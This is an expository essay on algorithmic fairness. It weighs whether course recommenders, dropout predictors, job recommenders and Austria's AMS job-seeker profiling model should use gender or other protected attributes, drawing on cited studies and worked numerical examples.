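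Supporters of penalties can reply that they wanted to avoid treating two students with identical records differently, as separate cut-offs do. But if the other features reveal gender almost completely, a penalised model avoids this only in form, because it can reconstruct gender and apply it. If the features reveal gender only partly, the model disadvantages women whose records are unlike most women's. In a programming course, those are likely to be the women who took physics and joined the computing club. The system then rewards girls for having typical interests, although it is meant to encourage them into computing. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such incentives could amplify the injustice the method is supposed to reduce.

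This criticism applies less to a penalty that targets prediction errors than to one that targets equal rates. Yao and Huang's penalty for lopsided errors made predictions more accurate in their simulation. But the model must still predict from the other features alone. In the original course, where mathematics grades carry no information about gender, any penalty that changes a woman's prediction also changes the prediction for a man with the same grade.

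### Using gender only to check

A university could also train a blind model in the ordinary way and use gender only in audits. This avoids giving weight to irrelevant proxies to close a gap. It also largely addresses the worry that advisors will read gender as a cause of low grades, since gender never appears among the reasons for a score.

An audit can find under-prediction by comparing the later grades of women and men who had the same predicted grade. In the original programming course, the auditors could correct the error only by using gender or by finding another feature that explained the difference. Such a feature is worth looking for, because a direct measure of what women are doing better would serve individual students better than gender does. If none is found, the university must either leave a known error uncorrected or use gender for more than audits.

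Auditors need to check what the recommender shows as well as how accurate it is. In *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness*, Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal (2025) tested four film recommenders. Precision, the share of suggested films that suit the user, was similar for women and men, but the recommenders showed more romance to women and more action to men. A course recommender could also have similar precision for both while showing programming mainly to men. Kheya and colleagues propose comparing women's and men's recommendations category by category.

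An audit can miss bias because of the features it holds equal. If auditors compare women and men with the same mathematics grade and physics record, any model that uses only those two features will pass, including the blind model that gives physics too much weight. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls this included-variable bias. If auditors leave physics out of the comparison, they may instead mistake a real difference in preparation for bias. They therefore have to decide which differences between women and men are legitimate before they can interpret the statistics.

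Other failures don't show up in the university's own records. If graders mark women down, an audit against those marks will show that a blind model overrates women, even though it underrates their work. The university will also have no grades to check for women whom the recommender steered away from the course.

An audit also needs accurate gender data. Suppose a university guesses gender from first names and misclassifies 10% of women and 10% of men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, the audit will measure a true gap of 0.4 as 0.32, because each guessed group includes some members of the other. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines this kind of mixing in insurance premiums, where auditors had to infer customers' race. Universities usually record gender already, so they have less reason than insurers to guess.

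### Using gender only if every group gains

The other kind of compromise allows gender in the score only where each group gains. It builds on work on separate models for each group, such as *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017). Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, illustrate the appeal with an invented hiring dataset in which the best women stand out by their university grades and the best men by their experience. Because men are the majority, a single model that ignores gender learns mainly from them, and it classifies 97% of men correctly but only 64% of women. Separate models classify everyone correctly, though only because the example was built that way.

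In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues proposed judging classifiers by whether each group would choose its own treatment, even if outcomes differ between groups. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) turned this idea into two guarantees and used them to decide when to give a group its own model. In *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2022), Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun used the guarantees to test any model that uses group attributes.

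The test compares the aware model with a generic one trained without the attributes. Each group has to meet two conditions, which the researchers call rationality and envy-freeness:

- the group's error with the aware model is no higher than with the generic model;
- the group's error is no higher than it would be if the model treated its members as belonging to another group.

Giving a model more information can improve its predictions for one group while making them worse for another, because training minimises error across the whole population. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with 101 invented patients, grouped by sex and age. A model that uses both attributes can add one correction for being female and another for being young, but it has no separate correction for young women. It makes 24 errors, compared with 50 for a model that uses neither attribute. All 24 errors are about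 young women whom the model without those attributes predicted correctly.

The same thing happened in real data on 1,152 people tested for sleep apnoea. Adding sex and age group cut the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%. But it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30, which a comparison of all women with all men would not have shown.

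Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the test on six clinical datasets, using sex and age in five and HIV status and age in the sixth. With the standard type of model, at least one group was significantly worse off in four of the six datasets when measured by error rate, and in five when measured by AUC or by calibration. Some groups were small and the significance level was a lenient 10%, so a few of these failures may be due to chance. None of the data came from education, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that adding gender helps everyone.

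More elaborate models did not reliably solve the problem. Training a separate model for each group removed every failure in one dataset, but in another it raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 percentage points, probably because there was so little data on them. A simpler remedy is to give the generic prediction to any group that the aware model harms. When a model used sex and race to predict deaths from kidney injury, the groups it harmed were Black men and men of other non-white races. Suriyakumar and colleagues calculated that the hospital could stop asking men about race and still reduce its overall error.

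For a university, this would mean checking results for women and men separately in each course, and by school background or age where there are enough students. With several hundred courses, some will pass or fail by chance. Leaving gender out would be sensible unless there is clear evidence that it helps, because students asked for personal information can reasonably expect to benefit from providing it.

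*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a newer approach that finds groups in the data without using demographic information, then trains a model for each group that the group would prefer to the other groups' models. In a course recommender, the groups might reflect school background more than gender. That could suit critics who object to scoring by gender, but the guarantee would apply to the groups the software found, and women as a whole might not benefit.

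### More accurate, but fewer recommendations

Adding gender passes the test in both versions of the programming course, whether women do better or worse than men with the same mathematics grade. The blind model's predictions are off by 0.2 for both women and men. The aware model removes these errors, while scoring students as the other gender would produce errors of 0.4.

If women earn 0.4 less than men with the same mathematics grade, and the blind prediction equals the mathematics grade, the aware model raises the mathematics grade a woman needs from 3.0 to 3.2. Women with mathematics grades between 3.0 and 3.2 lose the recommendation, yet this counts as a gain for women under the test because the predictions about them are more accurate. Their expected course grades are between 2.8 and 3.0. If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 0.8 around the prediction, 40% to 50% of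 these women would have earned at least a B (3.0).

Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that groups prefer accurate predictions, but acknowledge that this doesn't hold for every task. The assumption is natural in medicine, where patients with and without a disease both want the right diagnosis. Students may also want accurate forecasts of their grades, but they may feel differently about a list of courses, where a missing suggestion can do more harm than an unwanted one, as Prediger and Cole argued about careers. Zafar and colleagues' original idea was broader and allowed groups to compare the outcomes they receive.

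A university could therefore require a second kind of gain, for example that at least as many of the women who would earn a B are shown the course as before. The aware model would fail that condition here but pass it in the version where women do better than men. The university would in effect allow gender only when it raises a group's recommendations. Men could then object that the rule must apply to them too. But with a fixed cut-off, a gender gap in grades will usually mean that using gender gives one group more recommendations and the other fewer, so a condition that protects both groups would rule out most uses of gender that change recommendations.

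The guarantees also apply only to group averages. The woman who had programmed before is worse off with the gender-aware model even if women as a group are better off.

### Letting students choose

A user might prefer not to tell the recommender her gender. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider people who can report their group truthfully, report a different one or leave the question blank. Those who leave it blank get the generic prediction. If the model meets both conditions of the test, people get the lowest expected error by telling the truth. If it fails for some group, that group's members would do better to lie or leave the question blank. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider it coercive to use the attribute without asking in such cases.

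This gives universities a practical reason to meet the conditions, but it again assumes that students want accuracy. A woman who wants to see the programming course, and knows that the model gives women lower scores, has a reason to leave the field blank or enter "male".

Leaving the gender field blank can also reveal a student's gender. Suppose men disclose their gender because it raises their predictions, and women don't. If the university later fits a model to the students who left the field blank, most of them will be women, and the model will predict lower grades for anyone who doesn't answer. For disclosure to be a real choice, the university would have to score these students with a model trained on everyone's records without gender, and never use the blank itself as an input. It would also have to stop the recommender from reading gender from the student's administrative file.

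Students might reasonably agree to one use of their gender and not another. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend that an organisation that collects race only to measure performance should tell people so, and doing the same for gender makes sense. A recommender could ask separately for permission to use gender in audits and in scoring. It could also let students switch the use of gender in scoring on and off and compare the two lists of recommendations.

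## Does adding gender improve predictions or fairness in practice?

According to the accuracy argument, a recommender that doesn't use gender will make inaccurate predictions about people. One way to test this is to train the same model twice on real records, once with gender and once without, and compare the two models' predictions for people whose records weren't used in training.

### Predicting who drops out of university

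Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, compared models with and without protected attributes at one of the largest public universities in the United States. Their records covered 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 studying entirely online. The models used data from a student's first term to predict whether the student would fail to return the following autumn. The aware model had 58 features, mostly grades, test scores and course details. Four were protected attributes: gender, first-generation college status, underrepresented ethnic minority status, and high financial need. The blind model left those four out. Both learned from earlier cohorts and made predictions for students who entered in autumn 2018.

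The protected attributes made almost no difference to accuracy. Online, the aware model was correct for 75.8% of students and the blind model for 75.6%, a difference of roughly 14 people among 6,939. On campus, both were correct for 83.9%. With logistic regression, a simpler type of model, the blind version did slightly better online (75.4% against 75.2%). None of the differences was statistically significant, though the test treated the two sets of predictions as if they concerned different students. Comparing the models student by student would have detected smaller differences.

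Accuracy is also a weak measure here. The reported rates imply that about 15% of the campus students in the 2018 cohort dropped out, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than either model. The share of actual dropouts that each model identified is more informative, but it also differed little between the models, at 67.3% against 67.1% online and 54.1% for both on campus.

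To find out why, Yu and colleagues predicted dropout from the four protected attributes alone. The attributes explained almost nothing (0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction). Among the online students in the test, 49.5% of men and 40.7% of women dropped out. That gap of nearly nine points matters for equality, but it does little to help predict which individuals will leave. The other features also revealed a little about gender, though much less about the other three attributes.

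#### Small moves in the risk ranking

The researchers then ranked all the students in the test by predicted risk and checked how the ranking changed when they added the protected attributes. Among online students, women rose by an average of 50 places and men fell by 88, a difference of 139 places, or about 2% of the list. On campus, the difference was 31 places among 14,275 students.

Yu and colleagues regard these moves as a slight gain in fairness, because the group with the lower dropout rate moved towards higher risk. This effect, which they call compensating, is one of their two main reasons for including protected attributes even though accuracy did not improve. The other is their worry that leaving the attributes out amounts to ignoring inequality. They also think the attributes might have a larger effect at a university with larger gaps between groups.

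Whether these changes in ranking help disadvantaged students depends on how the university uses the list. If it keeps students with high risk scores out of a demanding course, men benefit from moving down. But early-warning systems usually offer help to the students at the top, so adding the protected attributes would shift help away from men, who were more likely to drop out. The test also added all four attributes at once, so part of the shift between women and men could come from financial need or another attribute.

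### How equally accurate models can disagree

Two models that are about equally accurate may still make quite different decisions, as Höltgen and Oliver (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. "Model multiplicity" means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

For example, suppose again that women score 0.4 lower in the programming course than men with the same mathematics grade. Suppose also that mathematics grades average 3.0 for both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that programming grades vary by 0.8 around their expected values. As before, the recommender shows the course to students with a predicted grade of at least 3.0.

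| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would earn at least a B | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Shown the course by the aware model | 37% | 63% | 26 points |
| Shown the course by the blind model | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A model is correct about a student if it shows the course to one who would earn a B or doesn't show it to one who wouldn't. By this measure, the aware model is correct for about 71% of students and the blind model for about 70%, even though one model has a 26-point gap and the other has none.

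The models disagree about 13% of students: women with mathematics grades between 3.0 and 3.2, and men between 2.8 and 3.0. These students could go either way. A woman in that range has about a 45% chance of a B, so showing her the course is right 45% of the time and not showing it is right 55% of the time. In general, changing the better answer to the worse one for a person with a chance p of success costs

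2 × |p − 0.5|

in expected accuracy. Here that is about 0.1 for each of the 13%, or 1.3 percentage points overall.

Höltgen and Oliver prove that, for a given loss of accuracy, a model can change the most of the best model's predictions by changing those for people whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. They also prove that the gap between groups cannot change by more than the share of people whose prediction changes, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. In the example, that limit is 13% divided by 0.5, or 26 points, and dropping gender changes the gap by the full 26 points.

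The table also shows that the aware model's gap is wider than the gap in grades, even though its predictions are right on average at every mathematics grade. The cut-off causes this, because the recommender shows the course to a man with a 55% chance of a B but not to a woman with a 45% chance, although their chances are similar. A university that defends the aware model because it reflects real results would have to explain why it shows the course to 37% of women when 42% would earn a B.

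### What logistic regression adds

Logistic regression can widen the gap further. It is probably the most familiar formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it works in two steps. First it adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, to get a total z. Then it turns z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If gender is a feature, the model raises or lowers z by the same amount for every woman. This shift changes the probability most near 50%, where the curve is steepest. In an example from Höltgen and Oliver, two people have identical records except for their group, and the model gives them chances of 95% and 90%, a difference of about 0.75 in z. Near the cut-off, where the gap decides the outcome, the same difference in z separates a chance of 68% from one of 50%.

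This is a mistake only if the real difference near the cut-off is smaller than the formula implies. That can happen because the model's single weight for gender is fitted to everyone, so it can be wrong for the people there.

Höltgen and Oliver found this in census data from New York. They predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year using only education and sex. The aware logistic regression predicted a high income for men with at least an associate's degree, usually a two-year qualification, but only for women with at least a master's degree. Near the cut-off, it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. The blind model predicted a high income for anyone with at least a bachelor's degree. They also tried gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees and doesn't have to apply one fixed adjustment for sex.

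| Model | Accuracy | Men predicted to earn $50,000 | Women predicted to earn $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware logistic regression | 70.0% | 47.7% | 21.2% |
| Aware boosted trees | 70.3% | 38.9% | 21.2% |
| Blind logistic regression | 69.9% | 38.9% | 44.9% |

The trees cut the gap from about 27 points to 18, so roughly a third of it came from the choice of formula. Their predictions matched the blind model's for all men and differed only for women whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Predicting that they earned less than $50,000 made the trees 0.4 points more accurate than the blind model, which implies that slightly fewer than half of these women earned that much.

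A defender of the aware model can say that it was right about women with bachelor's degrees, but a critic can reply that it rejected nearly a quarter of all women because their chances of a high income were just under one half. The blind model didn't produce equal rates either. It predicted high incomes for more women than men because more of the women had advanced degrees.

### Three larger datasets

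The New York example is artificial because it has only two features, so Höltgen and Oliver repeated the comparison on three datasets with fuller records. Two came from the US census, one on income with about 1.7 million people and one on employment with about 3.2 million. The third covered 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland and recorded whether they worked for at least six of the next 24 months. The protected attributes were sex and race in the American data, and gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. Höltgen and Oliver removed one attribute at a time, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of the dropout study.

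Removing the attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes increased it. The gap in positive predictions usually shrank by 15% to 80%. Removing race in the American data generally reduced the gap by about 20%. The largest reductions, of about 80%, came from removing sex from the logistic regression for income and from the boosted trees for employment. In the income data, the logistic regression that used sex had produced a gap between women and men far wider than the actual gap of 15 points.

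The choice of method affected accuracy more than the sex feature did. In the income data, with sex as an input, boosted trees were right 82.1% of the time and logistic regression 77.4%. A developer using logistic regression would therefore gain more accuracy by changing the method than by adding sex. Höltgen and Oliver report a similar pattern in their approximation of the Austrian model of job-seekers' prospects.

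They recommend using gender only with "a clear and well-founded justification". But they also warn against excluding protected attributes by default, since the benefits of including them may outweigh the harms in some health settings, and suggest testing models with and without them where possible. They don't claim that a blind model is fair, or that developers should never use protected attributes or logistic regression. They also didn't compare blind models with direct corrections such as separate cut-offs, which Lipton and colleagues found could close gaps with little loss of accuracy.

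The effect of dropping sex as a feature also depends on which group the feature hurts. In the income data, dropping it narrowed the gap because including it lowered women's scores, and women were already less likely to get a positive prediction. Where including it raises women's scores, as in the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, dropping it can disadvantage them.

### Race and age in opioid treatment

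A health care study shows that removing a feature can narrow one gap and widen another in the same data. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, used 366,825 records of American outpatients receiving medication for opioid addiction to predict who would leave treatment early and who would stay for more than 180 days. Error rates for women and men differed by less than three percentage points. The comparisons with and without a feature concern race, ethnicity and age.

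The table gives the results for boosted trees, the best of the four methods. A false positive is a patient for whom the model predicts an outcome that does not occur, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group false-positive rates. The comparisons by race cover only Black and white patients.

| Outcome and feature removed | AUC with feature | AUC without | False-positive gap with feature | False-positive gap without |
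|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving early, race | 0.689 | 0.688 | 27 points | 16 points |
| Leaving early, age | 0.689 | 0.689 | 10 points | 18 points |
| Staying over 180 days, race | 0.684 | 0.682 | 15 points | 11 points |
| Staying over 180 days, age | 0.684 | 0.677 | 33 points | 17 points |

Removing age from the model of early leaving raised the false-positive rate for patients over 55 from 41% to 48%. Without age, the model seems to have relied on other features that are stronger signs of early leaving in younger patients. This is the kind of error described in the accuracy argument, and it was not visible in the model's overall performance. When the model predicted who would stay, removing age lowered the false-positive rate for older patients from 44% to 28%.

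Race strongly influenced the aware model's predictions of early leaving, yet removing it barely reduced performance. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of the most influential features which ones the model needs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used race as a shortcut instead of finding clinically relevant patterns. Another explanation is that features such as employment and drug history carried much of the same information, so the model could use them instead. The 16-point gap that remained without race is consistent with that explanation, but different rates of early leaving also contribute to the gap. About 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients left early, and even a well-calibrated model will usually produce more false positives in the group with the higher rate.

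### A job recommender that never saw gender

Dropout and treatment models give each person one score, whereas a recommender has to choose among many options. The closest evidence on recommenders comes from France. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, audited a system they had developed with the public employment service. It learned from hires in one region between 2019 and 2022, using data on 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million advertisements. The service was not using it to make recommendations at the time.

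The audited recommender never used gender as a feature, so the audit can't show what adding it would do. Even without it, the recommendations differed between women and men. In a typical week, the jobs it ranked first for women paid 2.3% less and involved 2.9 fewer hours than those it ranked first for men. They were also 41 percentage points less likely to be in occupations where under a fifth of job seekers were women. A separate model could use the other features to predict a job seeker's gender correctly about 88% of the time.

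Much of the difference came from what people said they wanted. When the researchers compared women and men with similar qualifications and search criteria, such as desired occupation, pay, hours and travel distance, the pay gap fell to 0.4% and the gap in male-dominated occupations fell to about three points. Women's recommendations still matched their stated criteria slightly less well than men's did. Among comparable people who had found work, women were 14 points less likely than men to have taken a job in a male-dominated occupation, while the gap in the system's recommendations to the same people was six points. The recommender reproduced part of the labour market's division between women and men but did not make it worse.

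Bied and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining signs of gender. They trained a second model to predict gender from the recommender's internal summary of each person and job, and penalised the recommender when those predictions were accurate. With the strongest penalty, the second model was right only 53% of the time, close to chance. Among people who had found work, the pay gap in recommendations fell from 1.2% to 0.1%, and the gap in male-dominated occupations fell from 24 points to 5.

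The change made the recommendations less accurate. The job a person actually got was among the top 20 suggestions in 35.1% of cases before the change and 33.5% afterwards. The figure fell slightly more for women, from 36.6% to 34.8%, than for men, from 33.3% to 32.0%. Accuracy probably fell partly because the information that reveals gender, such as wanting shorter hours, also helps to find a suitable job.

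The loss is hard to judge because the measure counts a suggestion as good only if it matches a job the person took. If a woman would have been happy as an electrician but never applied, suggesting that job counts as a failure. Prediger made the same objection to early tests of interest inventories.

### Why the accuracy argument can still be right

These results conflict with the accuracy argument less than they seem to, because the argument doesn't depend on a large gain in overall accuracy. Even when adding gender doesn't improve accuracy, the models with and without it may treat some students differently. A study would need to count the students whose predictions differ and check which prediction was better.

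How much gender can add depends heavily on the other features. Yu and colleagues had a full term of university grades, which already reflect much of what gender might indicate. A recommender for new students may have only school grades and a few personal details, so gender could add more.

Rich features can make gender redundant, so that adding it does not improve accuracy, but the consequences for fairness depend on why it is redundant. Some features, such as programming experience, may explain the gap between women and men. Others merely reveal gender, which lets the model predict lower outcomes for women much as a model given gender would. The university can distinguish these cases by checking whether women and men with the same experience go on to earn the same grades.

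The effect of adding an attribute also depends on how large the group difference is and how much it varies from person to person. An attribute can improve predictions a lot when the same record predicts different outcomes in each group, as in the college admissions test by Kleinberg and colleagues. If the difference is small and similar for everyone, adding the attribute will mostly affect people near the cut-off. But with a cut-off of 3.0 and hundreds of courses, most students will be near the cut-off for some course.

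Researchers who use different fairness measures can disagree about which of two models is fairer. In the version of the course where women earn 0.4 less, the blind model does better on demographic parity and the aware model does better on calibration within groups. Höltgen and Oliver treat a smaller gap in positive predictions as an improvement when accuracy barely changes, while Coots and colleagues checked calibration. Both measures are valid, but a university has to say which one it uses before it can claim that including gender made its recommender fairer.

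The evidence gives little support for including gender by default to improve predictions when a recommender has detailed academic records. The case is stronger where records are thin and the university can show a consistent error in predictions for women or men. To look for one, the university can run models with and without gender on student records from before the recommender was introduced, when its suggestions had not yet influenced who enrolled. It can then check the grades of the students on whom the models disagree. In the original course, about 55% of the women recommended the course only by the gender-aware model would have earned a B, compared with about 45% of the men recommended it only by the gender-blind model.

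## When including gender lowers a group's recommendations

In the version of the programming course where women's recorded grades are 0.4 lower than those of men with the same mathematics grade, the recommender shows the course to fewer women when gender is included. If a woman and a man in a class that is half women both have a 3.1 in mathematics, the blind model predicts a 3.1 for each, and the recommender shows them both the course because its cut-off is 3.0. The aware model predicts a 2.9 for her and a 3.3 for him, so the recommender shows the course only to him.

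Women with her record do average 2.9, as a defender of the aware model can point out, but the university still has to ask why. The graders may mark women down, the course may serve women badly, or the mathematics grade may overstate how well prepared women are. The records can't show which explanation is right, because each would produce the same numbers.

### Three explanations for the same gap

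If graders take 0.4 off women's work and mark men's work fairly, her programs and his will both deserve a 3.3. No position supports the plain aware model here, since it underrates her even more than the blind one does. Defenders of the accuracy argument and people who want to compensate would both add 0.4 to her prediction before comparing it with the cut-off. Critics of scoring by gender would leave gender out of the model and take the names off the exam scripts. The test that each group should gain is misleading here because it measures predictions against the biased grades, which makes the 2.9 look like an improvement. Under any of these approaches, a woman who does 3.3 work in the course will get a 2.9 until someone fixes the marking.

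Suppose the marking is fair but the course is hostile. For example, students learn mostly in lab groups, where the men write the code and the women write the report. A woman who would produce 3.3 work in a better course will learn less in this one and produce 2.9 work, so the gender-aware forecast is correct. On the accuracy argument, the recommender should drop the course, which is defensible because the class would shut her out. But the forecast reflects the course as much as it reflects her, and the university runs the course. Hellman's rule against compounding injustice would forbid using the gap against her. Someone who wants to compensate would keep recommending the course and change the lab groups. Recommending it without changing anything would send more women into a bad class, while dropping it would leave fewer women there to complain about how it is run.

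The mathematics grade could also be the problem. Suppose schools give credit for homework, and girls earn more of that credit than boys. A woman with a 3.1 then knows less of the mathematics that programming needs than a man with a 3.1, and she will do 2.9 work in a course that teaches and marks her fairly. In this case the aware model works as its defenders say it does. Critics would answer that a short test at enrolment would measure each student's preparation, so gender would add little to the prediction. People who want to compensate for disadvantage would ask why the women know less. There may be no disadvantage to make up for if the only reason is how schools count homework, but if girls' schools taught less mathematics, there is one, and a preparatory class would address it.

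The records can't tell these explanations apart, but the university can collect evidence that would.

| Evidence | If grading is biased | If the course is hostile | If the prior grade overstates preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners re-mark the same work without names | The gap closes | The gap stays | The gap stays |
| Students with equal mathematics grades take a readiness test on the first day | No gap | No gap | Women score lower |
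| The university compares sections of the course | The gap depends on who marks | The gap depends on who teaches and how | The gap is similar everywhere |

Re-marking is probably the best first check because it needs few students. It compares two marks for the same script, so differences in ability don't affect the result. If the two marks typically differ by 0.3, re-marking the work of 30 women and 30 men would estimate the grading bias with a standard error of about 0.08. The other checks are weaker because students may choose their teachers, and a readiness test can miss the kind of preparation that matters.

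The explanations can also combine. Suppose re-marking accounts for 0.1 of the gap, the readiness test accounts for 0.2, and the university attributes the remaining 0.1 to teaching. The woman with a 3.1 in mathematics will then produce work worth 3.0, which is exactly the cut-off. Whether she should see the course depends on a tenth of a grade point that the aware model cannot identify.

### What the score is for

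So far, a low prediction has put her at a disadvantage. In an early-warning system, the same 2.9 might get her a tutor. The harmful mistake there is a prediction that is too high. If a model that ignores gender predicts 3.1 for an underprepared woman, she could miss out on help she needs.

Whether lowering women's scores helps or harms them therefore depends on how advisors use the scores. In one meeting, an advisor can use the same score to offer a student a tutor and to suggest an easier course. To know which effect matters, the university has to look at what happens to students after their scores are shown.

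### Austria's employment service

The best-known dispute over a gender deduction comes from unemployment, where a low score could bring help or take it away, depending on how low it was. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, started work in 2016 on a model of job seekers' chances of finding work. In October 2018 it announced plans to use the model to decide who should get the most support. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the design from official documents. The model sorted people into three groups:

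- The high group had at least a 66% chance of working 90 days or more in the next seven months. They would get less support, because the AMS expected them to find work anyway.
- The low group had at most a 25% chance of working 180 days or more in the next two years. They would also get less support, and an outside institution would look after them.
- The middle group was everyone else. The AMS would concentrate its spending here, including on expensive training.

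The AMS said that in its experience costly programmes did little to help the high and low groups get hired. Accounts differ on how much the low group would have lost. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, its members would have kept access to 90% to 95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training. Advisors could correct the model's classification. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) notes that the AMS piloted the system but never used it live.

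The developers published a logistic regression to illustrate how the model worked. It subtracted 0.14 from a woman's total before converting the total into a probability. It subtracted more for care duties, but only for women, so a father raising children alone had nothing subtracted for them. The president of the AMS defended this by saying that care duties had hardly any effect on men's job prospects in the data. According to the developers' figures, which Höltgen and Oliver cite, the model put 5% of women and 3% of men in the low group.

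A deduction of 0.14 would change nothing for most people, but near a cut-off it can raise or lower the support a person gets. A man with a predicted 68% chance of finding work soon goes into the high group and gets less support. A woman with the same record has a 65% chance, so she stays in the middle group and gets more. At the lower cut-off, the same deduction would turn a man's 26% into a woman's 23% and move her from the middle group into the low one. However, the published weights belong to the short-term model, which decides only who is in the high group. The long-term model decided who was in the low group, and the 5% and 3% figures show the results.

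#### Were these the real chances?

The AMS told its critics that the model showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This accuracy argument has some force. If employers avoid mothers, a model that ignores motherhood will overstate a mother's prospects to advisors, and she may not get help in time.

Besides informing advisors, the AMS was deciding where to spend money, so it needed to know how much training would improve each person's chances. A 20% chance of finding work isn't enough to determine that. A woman whose chances are poor because she has been at home for six years might gain much more from a course than a man with the same score and a serious illness, who might gain nothing. Höltgen and Oliver point out that the AMS assumed people with mid-range scores would benefit most, and relied on observational data to draw this causal conclusion.

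The predictions could also have been partly self-fulfilling. Allhutter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people in the low group get less support, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on that result. They note two things that might have slowed the loop. Advisors could depart from the model, and a separate policy had required equal funding for women and men, though it had recently ended.

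*Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) shows that the rule for allocating training places can widen or narrow the gender gap in re-employment. It uses an invented population in which care duties are the only reason women find work less often than men. When the employment service gives training to people in the middle of the risk ranking, as in Austria, the gap grows to 17 percentage points. When it puts people at high risk first, as in Flanders, the gap shrinks. Neither policy changes the overall re-employment rate much. This toy model can't show what would have happened in Austria, but it does show that an agency can fully accept the "harsh reality" and still choose a policy that narrows the gap.

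#### Five years in court

Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day advisors across the country were supposed to start using it. According to Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority held that profiling creates new information about people and so needs a clear basis in law. The authority also regarded the scores as automated decisions, because advisors might simply adopt them.

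The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that advisors had the final say. Three years later, the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that ruling. It agreed that the AMS had a sufficient legal basis for processing the data. But two weeks earlier, in a case about credit scores, the European Court of Justice had decided that a score can itself be an automated decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. The lower court therefore had to determine how much advisors would have relied on the model in practice.

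On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land reports that the court found that the advisors played a substantive role. They were trained, had to interview each job seeker first, and could correct a classification without the software changing it back.

By then the AMS had already deleted the whole system, in autumn 2020, because that year's order also covered stored data. The deletion included development work the agency valued at about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*. Eurofound's entry *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as support for the tool's "continued use", even though the tool no longer exists.

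The case concerned only data protection. The 2025 ruling did not decide whether it was discrimination to deduct points from women, or to count care duties against mothers but not fathers, so citing it as approval of gender as a feature overstates what it decided.

### Women at both ends of the scale

Two research teams have since tried to work out what the model would have done. Höltgen and Oliver had no Austrian data, so they used their Swiss records of unemployed people and counted how many men and women their models would have put in the low group under the AMS's 25% limit.

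| Model | Men in low group | Women in low group | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

Leaving gender out cut the gap by roughly two thirds with either method and barely changed the AUC. Boosted trees had produced a smaller gap than logistic regression in the New York census example, but here they produced one about six times as large, so a developer can't assume that a more flexible method will disadvantage women less.

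Höltgen and Oliver conclude that a gender-blind model could have been fairer and just as efficient. That is plausible, but AUC measures how well a model ranks everyone, and this dispute is about the few people at the bottom of the ranking. With boosted trees, about two women in a hundred left the low group when gender was removed. To know whether they belonged in that group, one would have to check how many of them found work.

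*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. It used published weights to rebuild the separate formula that the AMS, Austria's public employment service, had for young adults. In this formula, being a woman adds 0.20 to the total, and having care duties subtracts 1.05, but only for women.

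A young man with a predicted 63% chance of finding work soon falls in the middle group. A woman with the same record and no children has a predicted 68% chance, which puts her in the high group, where the AMS planned to offer less support. If she has a child, her predicted chance drops to 42%.

The young women in the study found work more often than the men, by nine percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference. The reported figures imply that it put about 21% of the women and under 2% of the men into the high group. Half the people it put there had not found work. About one in five of the women who stayed unemployed would have been in the high group, compared with almost none of the men who stayed unemployed. The test covered only about 200 people, some 20 of whom landed in the high group, so the exact figures are uncertain. The model was right for 67% of people, barely better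 than the roughly 66% it would have got right by predicting that nobody would find work.

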